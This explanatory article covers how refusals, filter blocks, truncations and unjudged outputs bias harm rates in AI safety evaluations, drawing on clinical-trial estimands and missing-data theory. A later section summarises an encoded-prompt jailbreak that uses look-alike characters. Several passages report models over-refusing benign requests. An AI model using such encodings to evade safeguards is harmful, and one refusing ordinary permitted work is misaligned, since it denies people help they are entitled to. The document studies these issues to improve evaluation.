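# Refusals, errors and empty outputs as missing data in AI safety evaluations

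## What is a non-response in a safety evaluation?

In a safety evaluation of an AI system, researchers send the system a set of prompts, many of them requests for harmful material, and count how often it produces harmful output. The main result is usually the harm rate, the percentage of prompts that get a harmful output. Developers, government institutes and academic groups publish harm rates to compare models, to track a model across versions and to argue that its safeguards work.

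A non-response is a prompt that did not yield a substantive answer with a usable verdict, whatever the cause. The model may decline to help, or a safety filter may block the request before the model receives it. A length limit can cut the text off, the connection can fail, or the grading program can return no grade for a complete answer. Survey researchers and medical statisticians have long dealt with the same problem when people skip a question or leave a trial, and their theory of missing data supplies most of the tools for handling it. The same outputs can produce harm rates that differ by a factor of four, depending on how evaluators treat non-responses.

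### From prompt to verdict

Evaluators usually access commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Requests to the API can fail for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an overloaded server or a limit on requests per minute, and the log then contains an error code. OpenAI's developer reference page *Cancel a response* lists codes that include `rate_limit_exceeded` and `image_content_policy_violation`, so the same field can record either a traffic problem or a policy decision.

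The provider's filter comes next. It is a program separate from the model that screens the input, the output, or both. When Google's filter rejects a prompt, the log shows a `blockReason`. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists three values for it, but only `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` gives a reason; the other two mean "unspecified" and "other". Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service instead returns "400 Bad Request" for an unsafe prompt, the general web status for a request that a server will not process.

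If the prompt reaches the model, the model may refuse in ordinary prose. The API treats that reply as a success, so evaluators have to find written refusals by searching the text for certain phrases or having a second model read it. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, searched the first 20 characters of each output for phrases such as "i cannot" and "i apologize". Phrase lists sometimes flag real answers as refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that 4 of 67 flagged responses were substantive answers, 495 to 1,353 characters long, with the flagged phrase somewhere in the middle. A model can also answer in the wrong format, which matters when scoring code has to extract the answer from the text.

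A second filter may act while the model is writing. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's classifiers can halt a response partway. The log then contains the stop reason `refusal`, the policy category and sometimes a fragment of text. The HTTP status is 200 (success) and a batch job lists the item as succeeded, so an evaluator who watches only the error rate will miss these stops. Google's output filter clears the text, leaving the finish reason `SAFETY` and an empty field in the log.

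Outputs also have a maximum length, measured in tokens, the units in which language models produce text. An output cut off by a limit on tokens, time or turns is a truncation. Reasoning models generate hidden tokens before the visible answer, and these count toward the same token limit. OpenAI warns in its guide to these models that a response can end as `incomplete`, with the reason `max_output_tokens`, before the model produces any visible text. It recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting.

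In the last step before scores are calculated, a judge, which may be a model, a classifier or a person, labels each output as harmful or not. Most large evaluations use a language model as the judge, and it can fail in all the ways just described. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of such judges, sorts every judge call into verdict, refusal or malformed reply. Its code has to recognise several refusal values, since Anthropic's API returns `refusal`, OpenAI-compatible services return `content_filter` and Google's returns `SAFETY` or `RECITATION`. Software that checked for only one provider's value would report a refusal rate of zero for the others.

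A missing verdict can also become a category by default. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used a model to classify 4,065 apparent refusals by type. The model returned an empty label for 4% of them (about 160), which the researchers put under "other". When they read responses in that category by hand, most looked like safety refusals.

Once the outputs have been judged, the harm rate is the number judged harmful divided by a denominator that the evaluator must choose. That choice requires sorting the failures by type first. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compares successive OpenAI models on accuracy and assigns every response to one of six classes: correct, wrong, format failure, refusal, truncation and API error. It removes API errors from the denominator but keeps refusals, format failures and truncations, which it counts as failures of the model. Keeping refusals in the denominator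 lowers an accuracy score, which makes the model look worse, but in a safety test it lowers the harm rate, which makes the model look better.

### Sorting failures by who failed

A non-response can come from four sources: the model, its provider's safeguards, the judge, and the infrastructure, which includes the limits and settings the evaluator chose. *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, uses reason codes that follow a similar division. It assigns `refusal`, `no_response` or `invalid_response_format` to the model's failures and `grader_failed` to a judge's failure, and it records server and network errors separately. The same defect can therefore be treated differently depending on its source. Inspect's standard scorers mark an unreadable answer from the model as incorrect, but they leave the output unscored when the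 judge's grade is unreadable.

The standard codes have no entry for the provider's filter, so a block by the filter would ordinarily be coded as the model's own `refusal` or `no_response` unless the evaluator adds a custom reason. This may not matter much when testing a finished product, because its users encounter the model and filter together. It matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know how the model would behave with a different filter or none. *UniSAFE* distinguishes "system-level" refusals, where the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing, from "model-level" refusals, which the model writes. Its researchers saw no sign of functioning safety filters in any open-source model they tested.

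It is harder to tell a model's refusal from a provider's filter after the fact. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, "safety_policy", and the researchers attribute the high refusal rate to the access path, not to the model's weights. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the code came from adjudication of the responses and a model trained on a single policy could refuse just as uniformly. A stop code from the provider would be better evidence of a filter.

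### Failures that look alike

Much of the difficulty comes from logs in which different events leave the same trace.

| Trace in the log | What may have happened | Who failed |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP 400 error | A filter rejected the prompt | Provider's safeguards |
| | The request used a setting the model does not support | Infrastructure |
| Empty text | A filter deleted the response | Provider's safeguards |
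| | Hidden reasoning used up the token limit | Infrastructure |
| | The model returned nothing | Model |
| Text that stops midway | A classifier halted the response | Provider's safeguards |
| | The output reached the token limit | Infrastructure or model |
| Complete answer, no label | The judge refused or gave an unreadable verdict | Judge |
| | The request to the judge failed | Infrastructure |

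On Azure, a 400 error can mean that a filter found the prompt dangerous. OpenAI's API returns the same error code when a developer turns reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't allow it. The filter's rejection shows how the system treats that prompt, but the invalid setting would cause an error whatever the prompt was, and correcting it recovers the whole run.

Empty text is easier to misread. When Google's filter blanks a response with the code `SAFETY`, it has judged the text the model generated to be harmful. The user received nothing harmful, but the model may well have written something harmful, so an evaluator who records the blank as a refusal by the model may be counting a harmful answer as a safe one. A blank caused by the token limit doesn't indicate whether the model was refusing or producing something harmful. In *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, the empty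 responses came mostly from Gemini models, and the researchers traced them to blocks by the API. *GMP* (2026), a content-moderation benchmark, also reports blanks from OpenAI's downloadable GPT-oss models, whose refusals mostly took the form of empty or null output; the smaller model failed on over 90% of instances. *GMP* attributes this to the models' safety training. That may be right, but a reasoning model that uses up its token allowance also leaves a blank, and evaluators need the stop reason to tell the two causes apart.

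Correctly identifying an output as truncated does not settle whether it should count against the model. Xu and Wu set no cap on output length, so they could reasonably count a truncated answer against the model. When an evaluator sets a tight cap, the cap alone may explain the truncation.

Readers cannot reconstruct any of this from a table of final scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to keep the logs of both the judge and the tested model, sort failure modes systematically, and record whether safeguards were on. The guidance mainly concerns capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but its advice about safeguards applies there too. For example, Google's configurable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, so two evaluations of the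 same model can differ in whether the filters were on.

### A classification of 11,528 calls

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) classified every call before scoring any, so the study gives a sense of how these failures are distributed. It belongs to research on AI welfare, which tries to infer what models prefer from their answers. The study has no harm rate, but its pipeline is the same as a safety evaluation's up to the point of scoring. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, and made 11,528 calls, 1,441 per model. Of these, 128 belonged to an open-ended interview with no score to extract. The other 11,400 used five question formats, and the percentages below are shares of those calls.

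Each response fell into one of six classes: valid, deflection, hedge, refusal, malformed or error. Truncation was a separate flag because a response can reach the token limit and still contain a readable answer.

The share of valid responses depended heavily on how Hung asked the question. When the prompt described increasing intensities in words, to find the level at which the model would stop accepting them in return for points, 92.3% of responses were valid. When it asked directly for an exchange rate between two outcomes, 71.9% were valid and 8.6% were refusals. The remaining 19.5% were neither, so an evaluator who tracked only refusals would have missed more than two-thirds of the responses that were not valid.

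Models differed even more than formats. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid answer every time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 63.3% of calls, with 18.4% refusals and 14.7% malformed replies. Hermes 3, a version of Meta's Llama with different later training, did so on 37.1%. Over half of its output was malformed, and 32.4% of its responses hit the token limit, compared with at most 0.8% for any other model. Truncated text that Hung examined during a pilot had wandered off the task before it was cut off, which suggests the model was the cause. The limit may also have been too low, and Hung proposes a higher one for a future run, which would show how much of the loss the limit caused.

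After scoring, 158 of the 3,000 combinations of model, format, outcome and repetition (5.3%) had no usable score. The losses were uneven, with five of the eight models losing none while Hermes lost 30.4% of its combinations and Claude 10.4%. Hung's statistical method needed a complete grid, so the main analysis used five models instead of eight.

### Three rates from one run

A hypothetical example shows the consequences for a harm rate. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful prompts to one AI system and gets the following results.

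| Result | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Refusal, written by the model or imposed by a filter | 560 |
| Substantive answer, judged harmless | 200 |
| Substantive answer, judged harmful | 40 |
| Truncated or empty output | 120 |
| Output without a verdict | 80 |

Only 240 prompts produced a substantive answer with a verdict. The other 760 are non-responses, and the evaluator can report any of three harm rates:

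- 40/1,000 = 4%, with every prompt in the denominator
- 40/800 = 5%, with refusals and judged answers in the denominator
- 40/240 = 16.7%, with judged answers alone in the denominator

All three rates have the same 40 outputs in the numerator. Dividing by 1,000 treats the 200 truncated, empty and unjudged outputs as harmless, which nobody has established. The 5% figure excludes those 200 but counts each refusal as harmless. The 16.7% figure also excludes refusals, so it covers only cases where the system answered and the judge reached a verdict.

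All three are arithmetically correct, and a reader who sees only one cannot work out the others without the counts. To choose between them, the evaluator must decide on the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate, and form a view on whether the prompts that drop out resemble the ones that remain.

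## Is a refusal a missing value or a result?

A refusal can be a result or a missing value, depending on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If the evaluator wants to know how often a product gives its users harmful material, a refusal is a result, because the user received nothing harmful. If the evaluator wants to know what the model would have written had it not refused, the outcome for that prompt is missing, and the evaluator must either obtain it some other way or assume it.

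### Three estimands

| Estimand | Status of a refusal | Rate in the running example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from the deployed system, over all prompts | Observed harmless outcome | 4% or 5% | Whether to release or buy the product |
| Harm among answered prompts | Outside the population | 16.7% | How closely to check the answers that get through |
| Harm had the model answered every prompt | Missing value | None without an assumption | How much to rely on safeguards that might fail |

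A company choosing a chatbot for its customers needs to know how often the deployed system produces harmful output. Refusals count as harmless outcomes and stay in the denominator, whether the model or a filter issued them. Both 4% and 5% are estimates of this rate, because the only missing outcomes are the 200 truncated, empty or unjudged outputs. The 5% figure excludes those 200, which amounts to assuming that they were harmful as often as the other 800.

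The harm rate among answered prompts describes the answers that users see. A firm whose staff will check each answer before it goes out could use it to estimate how many harmful answers they will find. But it is a poor measure of progress. Suppose the developer retrains the system so that it refuses 100 of the 200 prompts it used to answer harmlessly. It still gives the 40 harmful answers, but the rate rises from 40/240 (16.7%) to 40/140 (28.6%).

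The harm rate over all prompts equals the share of prompts answered multiplied by the harm rate among answered prompts, here 24% × 16.7% = 4%. A developer can therefore lower a product's overall harm rate by making its answers safer or by making it answer less often, and readers cannot tell which happened from that rate alone.

Harm had the model answered every prompt matters when the refusals might disappear. A developer who publishes a model's weights, for instance, has to expect that someone will retrain the model to stop refusing. Leaving aside the 200 unresolved outputs, the system in the example answered 30% of the remaining 800 prompts and refused 70%. If *q* is the share of refused prompts that would have produced a harmful answer, the quantity is

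0.30 × 16.7% + 0.70 × *q* = 5% + 0.70*q*.

The rate among answered prompts estimates what the model would do without refusals only if *q* is also 16.7%, which makes the total 16.7%. A model that tends to refuse the more dangerous requests would have a higher *q*, and at 50% the total would be 40%. *q* cannot be determined from the log.

### How clinical trials handle interrupted outcomes

Drug trials face the same difficulty. When patients stop taking the drug, switch to another or die, the planned measurement means something different or cannot be taken. The standard guidance is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical requirements for medicines. E9(R1) calls these intercurrent events, which are events after the start of treatment that affect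 how to interpret a measurement or whether it exists.

ICH separates intercurrent events from missing data, which it defines as data that would be meaningful for a given estimand but that nobody collected. A patient who stops the drug but still attends appointments has had an intercurrent event, while a patient who leaves the study has missing data. The same uncollected measurement can be missing data for one estimand and irrelevant to another. Intercurrent events also happen in ordinary medical practice, so researchers should not treat them as defects of the trial. By this logic, a refusal is an intercurrent event because users encounter refusals too, whereas a connection failure during testing produces missing data.

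The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events. It deals only with medicines, but all five carry over to refusals.

| Strategy | In a clinical trial | Applied to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final measurement whether or not the event occurred | Let the user rephrase, and judge whatever the conversation produces |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome had the event not occurred | Estimate what the model would have written had it answered |
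| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome | Count the refusal as a harmless output |
| While on treatment | Use outcomes up to the event | Judge what the system produced before it refused |
| Principal stratum | Study the patients who would, or would not, have the event | Study the prompts that both compared systems would answer |

Harm from the deployed system is a composite estimand. The while-on-treatment strategy suits systems that can stop partway through a response, such as those with Anthropic's streaming classifiers, because the user may already have read a harmful fragment. It also suits agents, which can take several harmful steps before refusing the next one.

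The hypothetical strategy needs the most care. ICH asks researchers to spell out the scenario, because a phrase like "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient did not need it. "Had the model answered" could likewise mean that someone switched off the filter, found a phrasing that evades it or retrained the model, and each route could lead to different text. Evaluators have an advantage over trial statisticians, who cannot rerun a patient's year without the side effects. A developer can run the same prompts with the filter off and observe the result.

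Death is the extreme case of an intercurrent event. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (Pham, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) discusses trials that measure quality of life in patients who may die before the assessment. The scores of those who die are undefined, which is called truncation by death. Four of the five strategies can still be used. The treatment policy strategy cannot, because it needs a measurement after the event. ICH advises against generally regarding the absent scores as missing. *Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes* (2025), a study of critical care trials, gives similar options: build death into the outcome, estimate the effect in patients who would survive under either treatment, or estimate it as if everyone had survived.

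A single-prompt test that ends in a written refusal has the same structure. The model never wrote an answer, so there was no harmfulness to record. When an output filter deletes finished text, an answer did exist, and that answer is missing data in the ordinary sense if the question is about the model. ICH recommends recording why data are absent, since a patient recorded as "loss to follow-up" may have quit because the drug did not work.

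### Comparing two systems

The harm rate among answered prompts is especially misleading when evaluators use it to compare systems. Suppose systems A and B receive the same 1,000 harmful prompts and every answer gets a verdict. System A answers 300 prompts, and system B answers those 300 plus 400 that A refuses.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 300 | 700 |
| Harmful answers | 30 | 135 |
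| Harm over all 1,000 prompts | 3% | 13.5% |
| Harm among answered prompts | 10% | 19.3% |
| Harm among the 300 prompts both answered | 10% | 5% |

On prompts that both systems answer, B gives harmful answers half as often as A. B's harmful rate among all the prompts it answered is still nearly double A's, because 120 of B's 135 harmful answers were to the 400 prompts that A refused.

Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the medical equivalent. If a treatment keeps weaker patients alive, the survivors in the treated group are weaker on average than those in the control group, so comparing the two groups of survivors makes the treatment look worse than it is. Some factor usually affects both survival and the outcome, such as age in the example from *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (2026). With AI systems, the severity of the request probably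 affects both whether the system answers and how harmful the answer is.

In symbols, let M(A) equal 1 if system A would answer a given prompt, let Y(A) equal 1 if that answer would be harmful, and define M(B) and Y(B) likewise. Comparing harm among answered prompts means comparing

P[Y(A) = 1 | M(A) = 1] with P[Y(B) = 1 | M(B) = 1],

and the two conditions select different prompts. In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed conditioning on both potential responses at once. This sorts the cases into four groups, which they called principal strata. For prompts these are the ones both systems would answer (300 in the example), those only A would answer (none), those only B would answer (400) and those neither would answer (300). Only the first stratum allows a comparison of answers with answers:

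P[Y(A) = 1 | M(A) = M(B) = 1] with P[Y(B) = 1 | M(A) = M(B) = 1].

In medicine, the corresponding difference is the survivor average causal effect, the effect on patients who would live under either treatment. Ding explains that it is hard to estimate because each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody knows who would have survived under the other. Without further assumptions, researchers can only use the data to put bounds on the effect.

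Evaluators are better off than trial statisticians because they can send every prompt to both systems and use the log to identify the prompts that both answered. Membership in this stratum is still a little uncertain. Most systems generate text with some randomness, so a prompt can draw a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, and a truncated output may not show whether the system was answering. If a company compares two models on live traffic and sends each user's prompt to only one of them, it has the same problem as the trial statistician, because it can't observe which prompts both models would have answered.

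Some statisticians doubt that principal strata help with decisions. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (2025) cites an objection by Stensrud and Dukes that a doctor choosing a treatment cannot see which stratum the patient belongs to. Someone buying an AI system has a similar problem, because they cannot tell in advance which systems would answer a given prompt. The 13.5% and 3% figures are therefore more useful to the buyer in the example, while the 5% and 10% figures are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether B's excess harm comes from worse answers or from fewer refusals. ICH suggests reporting the size of the stratum, here 30% of the prompts, with the estimate.

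### Whose refusal is it?

The stratum can become very small when systems differ widely in how often they refuse, as they do in *RefusalBench*, by Weidener and colleagues. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and within each set the protein-design task stays the same while the target becomes more dangerous. One set asks for a protein that binds to a common human receptor, then one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then one that binds to a bacterial toxin on the US list of controlled agents. All the prompts describe research tasks, and the benchmark measures refusals, not harm. The researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models.

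Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest strict refusal rate, at 0.1% of responses, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the highest, at 94.6%. Both models received the same prompts, so the prompts cannot explain the difference. Only about 38 of Kimi's roughly 700 responses were not strict refusals, so any prompt-by-prompt comparison of its answers with Llama's could use only those.

Refusal rates vary partly by provider. After adjusting for the type of task and the danger of the target, Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% confidence interval is 14.6 to 30.3 if the analysis groups responses by prompt, and 5.7 to 77.6 if it groups them by model. The wider interval is the right one to use, because the comparison involves only four Anthropic models and every response from a given model has the same provider. Even an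 odds ratio of 5.7 is a large effect. But provider doesn't explain all of the variation, as Kimi refused more often than any Anthropic model.

Nearly all the Anthropic refusals share one reason code, but this is weak evidence for the researchers' view that the access path, including any filters, explains the refusals. Their procedure automatically assigned that code to responses that came back marked as filtered, without consulting the judges, so the uniformity may partly reflect the coding rule.

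Two other results are more persuasive. On a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-designed system should refuse, the four Anthropic models refused in all 300 trials, and every refusal came back as content filtering. The researchers also tested five of the models on a subset of 36 prompts while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Across four alternative versions, the two Anthropic models' refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points. The other three models' rates changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points, with Amazon Nova Pro going from 0% to 86.7% when the instructions told it to refuse if in doubt. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation, because developer instructions would have little effect on a filter outside the model.

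If a filter caused those refusals, a hospital that buys access through the same API can treat them as results, since they show how the product behaves. For anyone studying what the underlying model would write about a toxin, they are missing values, and the model would have to be tested without the filter.

The label "refusal" also needs checking before it is treated as a result. The methods section of *RefusalBench* defines strict refusal as direct refusals plus non-responsive outputs, but the results count direct and indirect refusals. This changes little in the main run. In the test of system prompts, however, one judge labelled 58.1% of the responses it saw as non-responsive, including long technical answers. Counting non-responsive outputs as refusals raised DeepSeek R1's refusal rate with no system prompt from 15.0% to 93.3%, and most of the higher figure came from the judge's mistakes.

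### Refusals that do not track harm

Even a genuine refusal may be weak evidence of safety. A composite outcome can mislead if it gives the event the wrong value, and *The estimands framework* (2024), a primer on the ICH guideline, illustrates this with a Covid-19 trial. Patients who die may spend fewer days on a ventilator, so a trial that counts ventilator days could make death look like a good outcome. The trial can avoid this by giving death a poor score, or by counting the days that patients spend alive and off the ventilator. A harm rate has the same weakness, because a system that refuses everything scores 0%. A test made up entirely of harmful prompts cannot distinguish that system from one that recognises danger.

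*RefusalBench* includes benign prompts, so it can show whether a model refuses dangerous requests more often than harmless ones. Kimi refused 95.3% of the time on the most dangerous targets and 91.5% on harmless human proteins, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. For xAI's Grok 4.20, the rates were 81.7% and 3.0%, a difference of 78.7 points. Grok's overall refusal rate was about half of Kimi's, and a ranking by that rate would put Kimi first and Grok seventh. The benign prompts also reveal a change between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Both refused every dual-use prompt, but refusal of benign prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%.

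Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested this objection on encoded prompts. Attackers encode a harmful request, for example by replacing letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets, hoping that the model will understand it but its safety training will not apply. Benchmarks of these attacks usually include only harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues added benign prompts on matching themes and gave both kinds to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts under each of three conditions: plain text, plain text inside the template normally used to tell the model that the text is encoded, and encoded text inside that template. Their main measure is the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones.

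| Model | Plain: harmful / benign refused | Harm gap | Encoded: harmful / benign refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | +0.82 | 99% / 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | +0.81 | 91% / 30% | +0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | +0.79 | 93% / 48% | +0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | +0.37 | 91% / 63% | +0.28 |

The four models look almost equally safe on encoded harmful prompts, refusing between 91% and 99% of them, but their refusal rates on encoded benign prompts range from 30% to 99%. Llama refused harmful and benign prompts at exactly the same rate, so its refusals no longer depended on what the request was about. Under attack, Mistral's refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 38% to 91%, which would look like a large improvement on its own, but its rate on benign prompts rose even more, from 1% to 63%. The gap between harmful and benign refusal rates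 narrowed for all four models. Mistral's decrease is small enough to be due to chance, while the other three are statistically significant.

The template condition helps explain Llama's result. In a separate run, putting ordinary readable text inside the template raised Llama's refusal of benign prompts from 10% to 83% and cut its harm gap from +0.83 to +0.16. Most of the collapse therefore came from the wording around the request rather than the disguised characters. For Qwen, the template had almost no effect, while the characters had a clear one.

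Evaluators can still count refusals of text in look-alike characters as harmless for the deployed system and these particular prompts. Llama refused 99 of 100 harmful requests, so a user who sent them would have got almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues do not call the behaviour unsafe, and they take no position on whether refusing all such text is sensible, given how few legitimate users write this way. But the 99% figure does not support a prediction about other prompts. When the researchers switched to bold mathematical letters, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell to 59%. Mistral refused every prompt in that encoding, harmful or benign, because it could not read them, and a benchmark with only harmful prompts would record that as perfect safety.

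A test with only harmful prompts can also miss an improvement. Zhang and colleagues followed Tülu 3 through three published stages of training on the same base model. Refusal of encoded harmful prompts went from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance and, if anything, in the wrong direction. Refusal of encoded benign prompts fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap, the difference between the two rates, rose from +0.20 to +0.46. These models are small by current standards, and the comparison of all four rests mainly on one encoding, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems. But a test without benign prompts is flawed at any model size, because there is nothing to compare the refusals with.

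The harm gap is not a substitute for a harm rate. Under the look-alike encoding, Qwen's gap was far better than Llama's, but Qwen failed to refuse 9 of the 100 harmful requests and Llama only 1. Someone worried about catastrophic misuse might reasonably prefer Llama and accept more refusals of legitimate requests, which may affect some groups more than others. Reporting the refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts alongside the harm rate would let readers make that choice themselves, and the benign prompts add little to the cost of the test.

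## How does dropping non-responses bias a harm rate?

In the running example, the evaluator drops the 200 truncated, empty or unjudged outputs and gets a harm rate of 5% for the deployed system. Statisticians call this a complete-case analysis. The 5% is accurate only if the dropped outputs were harmful about as often as the other 800.

### The size of the error

Let Y equal 1 if the system's output for a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not. Let R equal 1 if the evaluator has a usable record of Y, and 0 otherwise. Write *m* for the share of prompts with R = 0, *a* for the harm rate among prompts with a recorded outcome, and *b* for the harm rate among prompts without one. The true harm rate over all prompts is then

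(1 − *m*)*a* + *mb*.

A complete-case analysis reports *a*, so its error is

*a* − [(1 − *m*)*a* + *mb*] = *m*(*a* − *b*).

The error is large when many outcomes are missing and the missing ones differ a lot from the rest. There is no error if no outcomes are missing or if the missing ones don't differ from the rest. The evaluator knows *m* and *a* from the log, but not *b*. In the running example, *m* is 20% and *a* is 5%, and the true rate depends on *b* as follows.

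| Harm rate among the 200 missing outcomes (*b*) | Harmful outputs among the 200 | True rate over all 1,000 prompts | Error of the reported 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4% | 1 point too high |
| 5% | 10 | 5% | None |
| 15% | 30 | 7% | 2 points too low |
| 30% | 60 | 10% | 5 points too low |
| 60% | 120 | 16% | 11 points too low |

If *b* is 30%, the system gave 100 harmful outputs, and the reported rate is half the true one.

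Here, *b* probably exceeds 5%. Refusals make up 560 of the 800 recorded outcomes, which lowers *a*, but they tend to be short and so rarely run into a length limit. Most of the truncated outputs were therefore probably attempts at an answer. If all 200 missing outputs were substantive answers, and were harmful at the same 16.7% rate as the 240 answers the judge scored, the true rate over all prompts would be about 7.3%.

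An error of this size can change which system looks safer. Suppose a second system receives the same 1,000 prompts, every output gets a verdict, and 70 are harmful. Its harm rate is 7%, so the first system looks safer with a complete-case rate of 5%. But if *b* is 30%, the first system's true rate is 10%, which is higher than the second's. The first system has the higher true rate whenever more than 30 of its 200 missing outputs were harmful.

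More generally, suppose a system reports *a* and a fully scored competitor has a higher rate *c*. The ranking is wrong whenever

*b* > *a* + (*c* − *a*)/*m*.

With 20% of outcomes missing, the threshold in the example is 15%. With 5% missing it would be 45%, and with 2% missing it would be 105%. A rate above 100% is impossible, so in that last case the ranking would hold whatever the missing outputs contained. A small amount of missing data can therefore be harmless, even if its cause is unknown, when the gap between the systems is wide enough.

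### Three ways for outcomes to go missing

Whether *b* differs from *a* depends on why the outcomes are missing. The usual classification goes back to Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examined when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the missing data. Besides Y and R, the classification uses X, the features that the evaluator recorded for every prompt, such as its category, length and language.

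Outcomes are missing completely at random (MCAR) if

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1),

so that every prompt has the same chance of losing its outcome. Suppose an evaluator sends the prompts in random order and the provider's servers fail for ten minutes. The outage removes a random subset, *a* and *b* differ only by chance, and the evaluator has lost some precision but nothing else. The random order matters. If the evaluator had sent all the prompts about weapons together, the same outage might have removed mostly those.

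Outcomes are missing at random (MAR) if

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X),

so that among prompts with the same recorded features, the chance of loss is unrelated to the outcome. Long prompts that time out are an example, as long as harmful and harmless outputs to prompts of the same length time out equally often. The name is misleading, because the overall harm rate can still be badly off. Take 500 short prompts with a harm rate of 2% and 500 long ones with a harm rate of 12%, for a true rate of 7% over all 1,000. If 300 of the long prompts time out, the evaluator is left with 10 harmful outputs from 500 short prompts and about 24 from 200 long ones. The complete-case rate is 34/700, or 4.9%. Within each length group the rates are still right, and averaging them in the original half-and-half mix gives 7% again, which is the idea behind reweighting.

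Outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that an outcome is missing depends on Y even among prompts with the same X. When an evaluation measures what the model writes, a filter triggered by harmful output makes outcomes MNAR. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the provider's filter deletes 80 of the harmful ones and nothing else. The evaluator sees 20 harmful outputs among the remaining 920, a rate of 2.2%, while the model's true rate is 10%. Only 8% of the outcomes are missing, but all of them were harmful, so *b* is 100% and the error is nearly 8 points. If the evaluation instead measured the deployed system, the 80 blanks would count as harmless outcomes, not as missing data.

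The mechanism also depends on what the evaluator recorded. If the log in the timeout example did not include prompt length, the losses would be MNAR, because the lost prompts would have a higher harm rate that nothing in the log could explain. Recording more about each prompt takes little effort and can turn an MNAR problem into a MAR one.

Evaluators sometimes assume that data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when this is hard to defend. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which tests statistical methods on incomplete tables of model responses, lists safety refusals alongside latency and rate limits as causes of MCAR data. Rate limits may well be random, but a safety refusal depends on what the prompt asks for. In *RefusalBench*, for example, Grok 4.20 refused requests with dangerous targets far more often than those with harmless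 ones.

Statisticians use these terms in more than one way. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's paper never mentions MCAR. It has a separate condition, that the recorded data are "observed at random", which together with MAR is equivalent to one version of what later authors called MCAR. Some authors also use "MCAR" for losses that depend on recorded features but not on the outcome, which others call covariate-dependent MCAR. In an evaluation report, "MCAR" could have either meaning, and the looser one doesn't justify dropping cases from an overall harm rate, as the timeout example shows.

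MAR is also ambiguous about whether it describes only the losses that happened or also those that could have happened. Seaman and colleagues recount a disagreement between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, over a dataset with no missing values. Heitjan called the data MAR because nothing was missing, but Diggle disagreed because values could have gone missing, with a probability that depended on the values themselves. The same question arises when an evaluator happens to get a complete run from a system with an output filter. Diggle's broader definition is generally the relevant one for a confidence interval, since the interval describes what would happen over many repeated runs.

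### When dropping cases is safe

A complete-case analysis gives a valid overall harm rate when *a* equals *b*. MCAR guarantees this, apart from chance differences. MAR guarantees it only if the features that affect which responses are lost are unrelated to harm. For instance, if prompts in one language time out more often but the system is equally harmful in every language, dropping the timeouts doesn't bias the rate.

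Other quantities are more robust. Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019) explain in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* that most regression models give unbiased results after incomplete cases are dropped if the chance of having a complete record does not depend on the outcome once the model takes the covariates into account. Dropping incomplete cases therefore does not always require MCAR, as many medical researchers believe it does. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015) explain intuitively why in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*. A regression estimates the outcome separately within groups that share the same covariates, so some groups can lose more cases than others without biasing the results, provided the cases left in each group are typical of it.

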